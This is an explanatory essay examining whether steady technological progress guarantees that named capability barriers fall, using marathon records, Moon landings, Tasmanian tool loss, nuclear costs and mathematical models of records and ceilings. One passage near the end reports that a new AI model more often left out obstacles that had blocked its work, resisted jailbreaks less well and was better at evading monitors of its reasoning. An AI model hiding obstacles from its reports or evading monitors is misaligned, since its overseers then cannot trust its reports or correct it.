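# Does Steady Technological Progress Mean That Every Stated Capability Barrier Will Fall?

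## The argument from steady progress

The argument from steady progress holds that any limit someone names for technology will eventually fall, because technology has improved over the long run and has seldom slipped back. Its proponents now apply it mainly to artificial intelligence (AI), usually in reply to a claim that machines will never do some particular thing.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a recent version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities and concluded that if the exponential growth continues, AI will outdo humans at nearly everything within a few years. He wrote that it was "not certain" to continue, but pointed out that it had a decade-long record.

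### Levels, barriers and ceilings

Marathon running can illustrate the terms, though it depends more on runners' bodies than on technology. A capability level is how well the best available technology does a stated task, on a stated measure. Here the task is to cover 42.195 km and the measure is the finishing time in a race that qualifies for records, so a shorter time is a higher level. The best-so-far record is the highest level anyone has reached. In the men's marathon, it went from 2:20:42 in 1952 to 2:00:35 in 2023, according to Men's Fitness' *Marathon world record* (2026).

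Such a record is monotone, which means it never gets worse. It can stand still, as it did for ten years after Belayneh Dinsamo's marathon in 1988, but a slow year does not erase a fast one. Since the record can't get worse by definition, the fact that it never has is not evidence of how fast this year's runners are.

A barrier is a level or task that someone says will stay out of reach. For the marathon, it was two hours. Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London on 26 April 2026, and World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) lists him as the first man under two hours in a record-eligible race. Eliud Kipchoge had covered the distance in 1:59:40 in October 2019, but that run did not count as a record. *Factors Influencing Running Performance During a Marathon* (Venturini and Giallauria, 2022) describes how he ran outside open race conditions and behind a rotation of 41 professional pacesetters. The date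 the barrier fell therefore depends on whether only record-eligible races count.

A ceiling is a level that a rising quantity approaches but never passes. In *The Citius End*, Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008) fitted curves to 3,263 world records set since the first modern Olympic Games and found that the gains shrink exponentially within each historical period. They estimated that the records stood at 75% of their final values in 1896 and at 99% by 2008. They inferred this ceiling from the fitted curves, and nobody has observed it directly. A one-hour marathon would require an average speed of 42 km/h, about twice Sawe's, and a run of broken records, however long, is no reason to expect one.

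### The steps, and who rejects which

With these terms the argument has four steps:

1. Over the long run, the capability level has not declined.
2. The level will go on rising.
3. The barrier stands at a finite height on the same scale.
4. So the level will cross the barrier.

Critics of step 1 deny its account of history. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) mentions regions that stagnated or regressed for long periods, and the old cyclical view of history, in which every period of growth is followed by a decline that returns things to where they began. Bostrom thinks the overall upward pattern is unmistakable, but he grants that people living during a long upswing could not tell from the upswing alone whether it was a permanent feature of history or a local one.

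Step 2 is about the future, so critics can reject it while accepting the record of past progress. Some expect a catastrophe or a political decision to stop development. Others expect improvements to run out, because people make the easiest ones first and each later one takes more effort.

Other critics dispute step 3, arguing that the barrier is not a level on the scale. A law of nature may make the feat impossible, which the physicist David Deutsch considers the only kind of limit that knowledge cannot overcome. Or the task may have no agreed measure, in which case "higher" has no meaning.

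Others accept the first three steps but deny that the fourth follows. They are right about the logic, because a level can rise every year forever and still stay under a ceiling that is lower than the barrier. To make the argument valid, its defender has to add the premise that no such ceiling exists. A related objection is that treating early success on a path as evidence that the path leads to the goal commits the first-step fallacy.

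A popular slogan has the same gap. In an interview with Stanford Seed (2024), a Stanford institute that works with entrepreneurs in emerging markets, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick gave business users the rule "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use." This is sensible advice for planning a product, but as a premise it implies only that AI will not get worse, and leaves open whether it will improve a lot or very little. Mollick did not claim more than that, and he said in the same interview that nobody knows how good AI is going to get.

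### Harris's three assumptions

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, gave a more careful popular version of the argument in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence requires only that people continue to produce better computers. He thought they would, "unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way".

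Harris developed this argument in a 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, in which he asked his audience to imagine two doors. Behind the first, progress in intelligent machines stops. He suggested that a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact could cause this. Because intelligence is so valuable, he argued, only something that destroyed civilization as we know it could permanently stop people from improving the machines. Behind the second door, the machines improve year after year until they are smarter than their builders.

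Anyone who doubts that the second door leads to superintelligence must, according to Harris, find fault with one of three assumptions:

- Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
- People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
- Human beings do not stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

The first assumption gives Harris a strong answer to anyone who says that matter cannot reach human-level intelligence. Human brains are made of atoms and have general intelligence, the ability to think flexibly across many domains, so physics plainly permits that level, and no law of nature rules it out for every possible machine. Most barriers lack an existence proof of this kind. The assumption leaves open whether engineers can reach that level by improving the machines they have.

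Harris supports the second assumption by appealing to motive. He argues that people will keep going "if we can" because they want cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer and a better understanding of economics and climate. The qualifier "if we can" matters because wanting an improvement is good evidence that people will look for it, but much weaker evidence that they will find it.

The third assumption extends the conclusion from human-level to superhuman machines. Harris supports it with a spectrum of intelligence that runs from a chicken through ordinary people to the mathematician John von Neumann, and says that it very probably extends much further. This is only a plausibility argument, and his point about speed is firmer. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine as clever as a team of university researchers would do about 20,000 years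 of their work in a week if it ran a million times faster than they do.

Harris overreaches when he says that the rate of progress does not matter because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". His claim holds if each year's gain stays above some fixed minimum, however small. It fails if the gains keep shrinking fast enough, since they can then add up to a finite total short of the goal. His two doors leave out this case, in which no catastrophe occurs, work continues, and the machines improve every year but by less each time.

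### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom makes a more general claim and hedges it more carefully. His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ..." will be obtained. He first gives a milder version, that if development continues on a broad front, one might expect people to obtain most such capabilities in the long run.

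The argument rests on the idea that short-term choices about research affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive. If funders neglect a line of work, another technology may deliver the same capability indirectly, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the neglected work so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

In the conjecture, "possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints, so it gives no reason to expect a physically impossible barrier to fall. "Important basic" excludes trivial or highly specific feats, which people might never bother with. Paraphrases tend to drop this second qualifier. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, refers instead to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which is a much larger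 set. The conjecture also applies only if research efforts continue, so one can accept it and still think that research will effectively cease before all the capabilities it covers are achieved.

Bostrom says that the conjecture is not a tautology, and he names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even an indefinitely prolonged effort would never reach it. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed and that is the only route to an important capability, even though research in general continues.

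Bostrom thinks difficulty is less likely to block progress permanently than it sounds. If the work only involves a large number of steps, each feasible by itself, it takes a long time but eventually gets done. A permanent barrier would require another kind of difficulty, such as an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and cannot be built by trial and error or from separately tested parts. Bostrom therefore asks doubters whether their doubt is about "ultimate feasibility or merely about timescales". A deliberate halt would have to be global and permanent, lasting over tens of thousands of years.

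These replies work well against the position Bostrom was attacking, that technology as a whole will level off not far above where it is now. To defend that position, a critic has to show that biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route to a radically changed human condition are all blocked. A critic who names one barrier for one technology has far less to prove, and Bostrom's argument about technology as a whole has little bearing on that case.

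In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue with few hedges that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, and that machines able to replace human labor entirely are inevitable. They run Mechanize, a startup whose business depends on this outcome, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminum on different continents in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Such cases show that a feasible invention seldom depends on one particular person. But they are all inventions that worked, so they cannot show how many of the technologies people hope for are feasible.

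The published replies mostly dispute step 2. A critic writing for the Cosmos Institute called the belief in inevitability closer to faith than to law, and noted that people have steered technology before. Kulveit objected in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the essay leaves out agency, including the possibility that humanity becomes better at acting together. Barnett and his co-authors concede one apparent counterexample, human cloning, which nobody has developed although it has been feasible for about a generation, but they argue that a generation is too short a test.

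### Four conclusions that people run together

That answer may be correct, but it shows how hard it is to disprove a claim without a deadline. "This barrier will fall" can mean that some technology will cross it at some time, that this will happen by a given date, that the present method will do it, or that it will happen at a cost anyone will pay. The first claim is the weakest, since it follows from any of the others and can be true even if they are all false.

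The alchemists' attempt to turn lead into gold shows how the four differ. *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, a May 2025 announcement from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, describes how lead nuclei that narrowly miss each other in its collider can lose three protons and become gold. Physicists had already made gold by other nuclear means. The barrier has therefore fallen, but centuries after the alchemists and not by their method, because chemistry cannot change one element into another. A medieval optimist who trusted in progress would have been right that lead could become gold, but would still have lost the money he spent on furnaces. The process is also absurdly expensive for what it produces. The collider's four main experiments made about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, or 29 picograms, and each nucleus lasted a tiny fraction of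 a second.

Predicting a date requires knowing the rate of progress as well as its direction, and people can be right about the direction but badly wrong about the rate. An earlier analysis cited by Venturini and Giallauria predicted a two-hour marathon in 2021 or 2022, some four years too early by the official measure. Forecasts for AI, by contrast, have moved earlier. The community estimate on the prediction site Metaculus for the first truly general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares expect dangerous AI to arrive but decline to say when. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that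 the first test was six years away. Harris also gives no date. Amodei does, so his argument depends on the exponential trend continuing, while Harris's requires only continued improvement.

Harris and Bostrom do not specify a method; any physical system or any possible technology would satisfy their claims. Amodei expects powerful AI to be "likely similar to today's LLMs in form" (large language models, the systems behind current chatbots), though he allows for a different architecture. His evidence fits that narrower claim because it consists of scaling laws, the regularities by which AI systems improve as developers add computing power and training. A critic who says that language models will stall short of some barrier and an optimist who says that machines will one day cross it may both be right, though they often argue as if their claims conflict.

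Trend arguments most often leave out cost. Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. Barnett and his colleagues use the same distinction to explain why regulation could hold back nuclear power, since coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric plants do about the same job for nearly as little money. They expect full automation to avoid this problem because it would be so much more productive than tools that assist a human worker. That claim depends on future prices and substitutes, so improvement in what machines can do is not evidence for it unless the cost of running them is also considered.

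## Whether capabilities are ever lost

Step 1 of the argument, that the capability level has not declined over the long run, is less certain than it sounds, because people who agree to it often have the best-so-far record in mind. Technology never goes backwards by that measure, because a best-so-far record cannot fall by definition. But a forecast has to be based on the level, since the next improvement has to start from what people can do now, and there are historical cases in which the level has fallen.

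### Moon landings after 1972

Twelve men walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. The record for crewed landings still stands, but the ability to land people there disappeared after the last Apollo flight and has not returned as of late 2026.

The United States lost the ability to land people on the Moon mainly because NASA's funding fell. Carlini, a computer scientist, writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that NASA's share of the federal budget rose from 0.1% in 1958 to about 1% in 1961 and about 4% in 1965. It then halved within five years and never recovered. Carlini points out that someone in the 1960s could reasonably have expected from the earlier trend that there would be a Moon base and people on Mars.

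NASA has now recovered part of the capability. Artemis II, launched on 1 April 2026, took four astronauts around the Moon, the first crew to go there since Apollo, as Lada (2026) reported in *When will NASA launch Artemis III*. Landing is harder, and NASA has moved it back from Artemis III to Artemis IV, according to Discover Magazine's *Major Changes to NASA's Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions*. In its October update, NASA said that Artemis III will stay in Earth orbit in 2027 to practise docking with test versions of two commercial landers, and that Artemis IV will attempt the landing in 2028. Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) notes that outside experts doubt that date. China is aiming for 2030. If NASA keeps to its schedule, the gap between crewed landings will have lasted 56 years.

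A defender of step 1 can reply that the United States never forgot how to reach the Moon and only stopped paying for it. That is largely right, and if "capability" means what a country could do given enough years and money, the level may never have dropped. But by that definition, the United States was already capable of a Moon landing in 1961, eight years before it made one. Lori Glaze, who runs NASA's exploration programme, used the word in its everyday sense when she told a conference in June that "we're trying to bring back that capability", according to MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year*.

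The new route to the Moon also differs from the old one. SpaceX's lander will refuel in Earth orbit, and Blue Origin's will use separate stages to push it towards the Moon. This fits Bostrom's view that a neglected capability tends to return through some other technology. His conjecture is about the very long run, so a gap of half a century is compatible with it.

### Skill loss in Tasmania

The Moon landings stopped without anyone needing to forget how to do them. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that people can also lose a skill they still want because too few of them are learning it.

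Henrich's case was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the islanders had only about 24 kinds of tool by his count. He listed bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs among the things they had probably lost or never developed. The decline in bone tools is the best dated. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record soon after that.

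In Henrich's model, each generation contains N learners, who all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Their copies are imperfect. A typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount α, and the learners' results scatter around that typical result by an amount β. Because of the scatter, a few lucky or inventive learners may end up better than the expert they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. With the bell-like curve that Henrich uses for the scatter (a Gumbel distribution), the best of N learners lands on average β(ε + ln N) above the typical one, where ε is about 0.577. The average skill in the population therefore changes in each generation by

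Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill grows only if the luck of the best learner outweighs the typical shortfall, which requires N to be greater than e^(α/β − ε). If a skill is hard to copy, with α eight times β, the threshold is about 1,700 learners. When a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, that skill goes from slow improvement to steady decline. For an easier skill, with α seven times β, the threshold is about 600, so the same shrinkage only slows the improvement. Henrich put the number of Tasmanian learners at 800 to 1,000. His model predicts that a population of that size will lose its most difficult techniques while its simple ones hold steady or improve. He notes that Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer.

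Other researchers had suggested that the Tasmanians gave up these things because they were not worth the trouble in a cold maritime climate. Henrich replied that people in Tierra del Fuego, which lies farther south and has a similar landscape, used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north.

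The archaeological evidence has not held up well. *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) traces Henrich's statement that mainland Australians had hundreds of additional tools to a rough estimate that pooled several peoples. Systematic counts of the tools used for getting food exist for five Aboriginal populations and range from 11 to 16. The Tasmanians had 11, as did the Tiwi, who are also islanders. The two mainland groups had the most tools, so the counts do not rule out an effect of isolation, but they make it look much smaller.

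The loss of fishing is also disputed. Henrich called it perhaps the most striking of the losses, but some historical records describe Tasmanians eating fish, and the ancient fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich discussed the seal theory and argued that his model did not depend on fishing.

Bone points are therefore the only tool that the Tasmanians certainly stopped making. They made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something abrasive. They kept making bark canoes and woven baskets, which are much harder to make. Under Henrich's model, a population large enough to keep making canoes should also have been able to keep making bone points. Collard and his co-authors think it more likely that people no longer needed bone points, which they may have used to make clothing. If so, the Tasmanians stopped making them for much the same reason that people stopped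 landing on the Moon.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) challenged the model itself in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objecting that the model's result depends on everyone copying the best performer. If people copy only their parents, or whatever most others do, the link with population size disappears. Learners can also make up for a lack of gifted teachers by practising longer. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that adding some copying of parents slows the change but doesn't move the threshold, as long as people sometimes copy someone more skilled.

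Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight adequate tests and reported that six found no effect of population size. One of the two that did was Collard, Ruttle and colleagues' *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), which found richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations among 40 farming and herding groups. Henrich and his co-authors object that the negative tests used census figures, when the relevant number is how many people share knowledge. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. In a later experiment, however, people improved a paper plane design over successive generations when they had one earlier plane to learn from, but not when they had two or four. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* suggests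 that the extra planes may have overloaded their memory.

Tasmania is a poor example of a people forgetting how to do something. Henrich and his co-authors set the Tasmanian evidence aside for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on it. But as the model shows, any skill that exists only in people's heads is vulnerable, because every generation has to relearn it from imperfect copies.

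### The rising cost of nuclear power

A technology can also get worse on one measure while people still use it every day. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares the long-run costs of nuclear power, solar modules and coal. Electricity from US nuclear plants generally became two or three times as expensive over the decades after commercial nuclear power began in 1956. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The price of coal fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend. For several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

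Whether nuclear power lost a capability depends on the task. American engineers could still generate electricity by fission, but plants became more expensive to build, and the cheapest on record are still those from earlier years. The higher cost does not prove that engineers became less skilled. Costs can rise because builders are out of practice, but also because wages go up or regulators demand more safety.

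Someone who wants cheap electricity from any source would reach a different conclusion, because solar power improved while nuclear power became more expensive. (Farmer and Lafond warn that module prices exclude the rest of a solar installation, so their figures do not directly compare the cost of electricity.) If several methods can do a task, our capability at that task depends on the best method, and falls only when that method gets worse and no other makes up the loss. Step 1 is therefore safer for broad tasks than for particular methods. This favours Harris and Bostrom, whose arguments do not depend on which technology does the job, over anyone whose argument depends on one design.

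### What keeps a capability alive

Writing prevents some of the loss described in Henrich's model, because a manual does not get worse each time someone reads it. But a written design still needs people with the skill to build it. NASA's Artemis programme manager, Jeremy Parsons, said in October that the agency was "rebuilding our core competencies" instead of continuing to outsource its expertise. His example was a fuel-line part that NASA redesigned, built and tested itself in five months, at about a tenth of an outside supplier's earlier estimate.

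Skill also needs regular use, which is one reason NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants more frequent flights. A capability also depends on suppliers, who may close or move to other work when orders stop. NASA is now developing two landers and two options for its rocket's upper stage, partly so that no single supplier can delay the landing.

Practice and suppliers cost money, so they last only while somebody wants the result enough to pay for it. Demand is therefore the most important of the four. A capability that many customers rely on every day, such as making steel, is unlikely to be lost, but one that depends on a single government's budget can disappear within a few years, even if the archives are complete.

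### AI models as exact copies

AI is better protected against this kind of loss than any earlier technology. What a language model learns in training is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that a computer can copy without error. A copy on another machine can do whatever the original could, without anyone having to relearn the skill. If an AI company lost its whole staff but kept the weights and the software to run them, its best model would be as capable as before. The company would probably lose much of its ability to build a better one, since that also depends on experienced people.

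Stored weights still need suitable chips, electricity and an owner who is willing to run them. Most customers also depend on what a company currently offers, which may not be the best model it has stored. And a model with fixed weights can do worse on a task if the task changes. For example, a model trained on the tax rules of 2026 will give more wrong answers in 2030.

New versions can also be worse than old ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But in two of the company's tests of model behaviour, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes other problems from OpenAI's safety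 report. The company found that resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had slipped, and it adjusted the models' refusals in response. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, an added ability that makes the model less safe.

Omitting obstacles looks more like a change in habits than a loss of ability, because OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex. A much-discussed early case was similar. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop in working programs came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. The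 programs had not necessarily become worse, but the change was still a real problem for customers whose software relied on them.

Such regressions do not lower the best level available as long as users can go back to the older version. They matter more for barriers that combine several requirements. For example, the claim that AI will never be reliable enough to work unsupervised can be refuted only by a single system that combines ability, honest reporting and resistance to manipulation, and a new model can improve in ability while getting worse at the other two.

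Step 1 therefore holds for AI in a limited form. The best stored model's performance on a fixed test will not fall as long as someone keeps the weights and is able and willing to run them. Few historical technologies were so secure against loss. But exact copying does not by itself produce improvement. In Henrich's equation, it makes both α and β zero, so skill neither declines nor improves from one generation to the next.

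## Why a level that never falls may still not reach a barrier

Suppose a capability's level can rise or stand still but never fall. If the level is unbounded, it eventually exceeds every finite height. Otherwise, there is some height it never exceeds, and it gets closer and closer to the lowest such height, which is its ceiling.

Mathematicians call this result the monotone convergence theorem. The proof starts with any margin just below the ceiling, however thin. The level must enter that margin at some point, because otherwise it would never exceed the bottom of the margin, and the ceiling is by definition the lowest height that the level never exceeds. Once inside, the level stays there, since it cannot fall or pass the ceiling. The textbook *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I 3rd Edition* gives the same proof in symbols.

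A level that never falls passes a barrier only if it has no ceiling or its ceiling is higher than the barrier. We cannot tell whether either condition holds just from the fact that the level has never fallen.

### Gains that shrink

Consider a test score that starts at 50 out of 100 and after n years stands at

100 − 50 × 0.8^n

The score starts at 50 and each year closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 100, so it rises every year. It is 60 after one year, 68 after two and 74.4 after three. It passes a barrier at 95 in year 11, when it rises from 94.6 to 95.7. But it never reaches 100, because the yearly gains of 10, 8, 6.4 and so on would add up to the full 50 points only if they continued forever. A sceptic who named 95 as the limit would be wrong, but the same steady improvement is consistent with a limit of 100.

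Shrinking gains do not always imply a ceiling. A level on a scale with no maximum might also start at 50 but gain 10 points in the first year, 10/2 in the second, 10/3 in the third, and 10/n in year n. These gains also shrink towards zero, yet their sum eventually exceeds any number, and the level passes 100 in year 83. It has reached only 79 after ten years, and it does not gain more than the test score in any of the first twelve. Harris's remark that any progress is enough holds for gains that shrink like 10/n but not for gains that shrink by a fifth each year.

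The choice of measure also matters. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so the error rate may be more informative. For the test score above, the error rate starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year. It eventually drops below any rate above zero, but it never reaches zero. The barrier "it will never be free of error" therefore stands forever, even though "it will never make fewer than one error in a thousand" falls in year 28.

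### Levels that sometimes fall

A level can also cross a barrier even if it sometimes falls. One that starts at 50, then rises by three points one year and falls by two the next, reaches 100 in year 95. Even without an upward trend, a level that moves one point up or down on each toss of a fair coin is certain to reach any given height eventually, although the average wait is infinite.

The historical losses show that capabilities sometimes decline, which refutes step 1. The conclusion may still be true, because a country that stopped landing people on the Moon can start again and then go further.

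### Repeated chances of a breakthrough

Some barriers fall all at once, as when somebody proves a mathematical conjecture. For these, it is more natural to ask how likely a breakthrough is each year than how much the level rises.

Let p₁ be the chance of a breakthrough in year 1, p₂ the chance in year 2, and so on, with each year independent of the others and no single year certain to succeed. The probability that the barrier still stands after N years is

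(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

If the sum of the chances, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, is infinite, this product shrinks to zero and the barrier is certain to fall. If the sum is finite, the barrier has some chance of standing forever.

Since 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), the probability of survival is at most e raised to minus the sum of the chances. This bound goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then after some year the remaining chances add up to less than 1. The probability of any success after that year is at most this remaining sum, so there is a positive probability of failure in every later year. There is also a positive probability of failure in every year up to that point, because there are only finitely many of them.

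The table compares three cases.

| Chance of a breakthrough in year n | Barrier stands after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1/(n+1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/(n+1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

Suppose a barrier still standing at the start of year n has a 1/(n+1) chance of falling that year. Its chance of surviving N years is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on up to N/(N+1), which cancels to 1/(N+1). The barrier is certain to fall eventually, but the average wait is infinite. It has an even chance of falling in the first year, and if it survives the first 99 years, it has an even chance of lasting another 100.

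If the chance of breaking the barrier in year n is 1/(n+1)², the chances begin at 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and the probability that the barrier still stands after N years is (N+2)/(2N+2). This approaches one half, so the barrier has a 50% chance of standing forever even though people try every year and every attempt could succeed. If an attempt does succeed, it will probably be an early one. Having a chance every year guarantees eventual success only if the chances stay large enough.

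Real attempts are seldom independent, because they may all fail for the same reason. Suppose a feat has a 20% chance of being impossible and, if it is possible, a 10% chance of being achieved in each year of trying. The barrier then has a 20% chance of standing forever. After 20 years without success, the probability that the feat is impossible rises to 67%. The rule about sums still works if each p is the chance of a breakthrough in that year given that none has come before. Those chances shrink fast enough as failures accumulate that their sum is finite.

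### The best of many draws

Economists who study growth often model research as a lottery in which researchers draw techniques at random and everyone uses the best one drawn so far. Kortum used such a model in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) to explain why the number of American industrial scientists and engineers had grown so much while the number of patents stayed roughly flat. The published version is *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997).

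In the model, people can use a technique forever once someone has found it, so the level never falls. But each new record is harder to beat. After I draws, each of them is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/I. These chances sum to infinity, so new records never stop coming, though on average there are only about 5 in the first 100 draws and about 14 in the first million. This holds for any continuous distribution of techniques, even one that lies entirely below a ceiling, so an endless supply of new records is no evidence against a ceiling.

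How high the record climbs depends on the distribution. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved a theorem that covers nearly every case. Let K be the number of draws so far and Z the best of them. Let T(x) be the tail probability, the chance that a single draw comes out above x. T(Z) is then the chance that the next draw will beat the record. Jones showed that as K grows, K × T(Z) settles to a fixed probability distribution:

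the probability that K × T(Z) is at least m approaches e^(−m)

In the proof, the record Z is below x only if all K draws are, which has probability (1 − T(x))^K. If x is the value for which T(x) = m/K, then K × T(Z) is at least m exactly when the record is no higher than x. The probability of this is therefore (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows.

The limit has an average of 1 for any distribution of the draws, so after 1,000 draws the next one has roughly one chance in 1,000 of beating the record. Setting K × T(Z) equal to 1 and solving for Z gives the typical record.

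If the draws are spread evenly between 0 and 15, then T(x) = 1 − x/15 and the typical record after K draws is 15 × (1 − 1/K). The distance to the ceiling of 15 halves each time the number of draws doubles. After 100 draws the record is about 14.85, and after a million it is still below 15.

If the draws have a unit exponential tail, then T(x) = e^(−x). Techniques exist at every height, but each extra point of height makes them about 2.7 times as rare. Solving K × e^(−Z) = 1 gives Z = ln K, so the record Z grows with the logarithm of the number of draws K.

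A Pareto tail is thicker, so extreme draws are less rare. With an exponent of 2, T(x) = 1/x² for x above 1, and the typical record is the square root of K.

| Distribution of draws | Typical record after K draws | Draws for a record of 10 | Draws for a record of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, from 0 to 15 | 15 × (1 − 1/K) | 3 | Impossible |
| Unit exponential | ln K | about 22,000 | about 485 million |
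| Pareto, exponent 2 | √K | 100 | 400 |

Suppose researchers work at a constant pace and take ten years to reach a record of 10. They will reach 20 after 40 years in total with the Pareto tail, after about 220,000 years with the exponential tail, and never with the ceiling at 15.

Luck affects the record much more when the distribution has a thick tail. After 100 draws from the Pareto distribution, the record lies between about 6 and 44 nine times out of ten. After 22,000 draws from the exponential distribution, it lies between about 9 and 13 equally often.

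A fixed barrier does not get harder to pass as new records become rarer. With the exponential tail, each draw has the same chance of landing above 20, about one in 485 million, whether it is the tenth or the billionth, so the barrier at 20 is certain to fall if the draws never end. "Ideas are getting harder to find" is therefore a good objection to a forecast with a date, but not to the claim that a barrier will fall someday. To refute that claim, a critic has to argue that no draw can land beyond the barrier or that the draws will run out, and Bostrom's conjecture already allows for both.

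### How combinations multiply the draws

If the tail were exponential, growth would slow down in a way that economies have not. Kortum therefore argued that the tail must be Pareto, the only distribution for which each new record improves on the last by the same percentage on average. If the exponent is 2 and the number of draws grows by 4% a year, the record grows by 2% a year.

Jones answers that the draws multiply faster than Kortum assumed. He took the idea from Weitzman's *Recombinant growth* (1998), which compares invention to an agricultural station breeding new plants by crossing existing varieties. If an idea is a recipe that may include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number. With an exponential tail, raising the record from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many draws. Researchers can get roughly that increase with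 less than twice as many ingredients, since 15 ingredients allow 32,768 recipes and 29 allow about 537 million.

With N ingredients and a unit exponential tail, the typical record is the logarithm of 2^N, or about 0.69 × N. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the record does too, and its growth is exponential even without a Pareto tail. Jones showed that the result depends on the shape of the tail. With a bell curve, the record grows half as fast as the number of ingredients. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has an even thinner tail, and with it the record rises by only a constant amount each year. If the distribution has a ceiling, the record can approach the ceiling as recipes are added but cannot exceed it.

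Jones used patent counts to compare his model with Kortum's. In Kortum's model, each improvement is a constant percentage, so a steady flow of improvements is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model, the typical improvement is small, so steady growth requires more and more of them. The United States granted about 40,000 patents to its own inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. That fits Kortum's model, but the figure for 2019 was 186,000. A count of breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. The evidence favours Jones's model only modestly, because the breakthrough count rose unevenly and Jones concedes that legal changes may have altered what a patent represents.

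Drug patents provide more direct evidence that inventors recombine. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) broke patented anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the chemical building blocks that govern how a molecule behaves. From 1990 to 2010, 79% of the new drugs recombined groups that earlier drugs had used, and 13% introduced a new group. In a growth model fitted to these data, switching off recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run. The drug shares are measured, but the effect on growth is a model's output, and both come from one small branch of medicine. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with new groups drew a stronger stock market response and more citations from later patents, so a typical recombination seems to be the smaller advance.

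### Where the assumptions can fail

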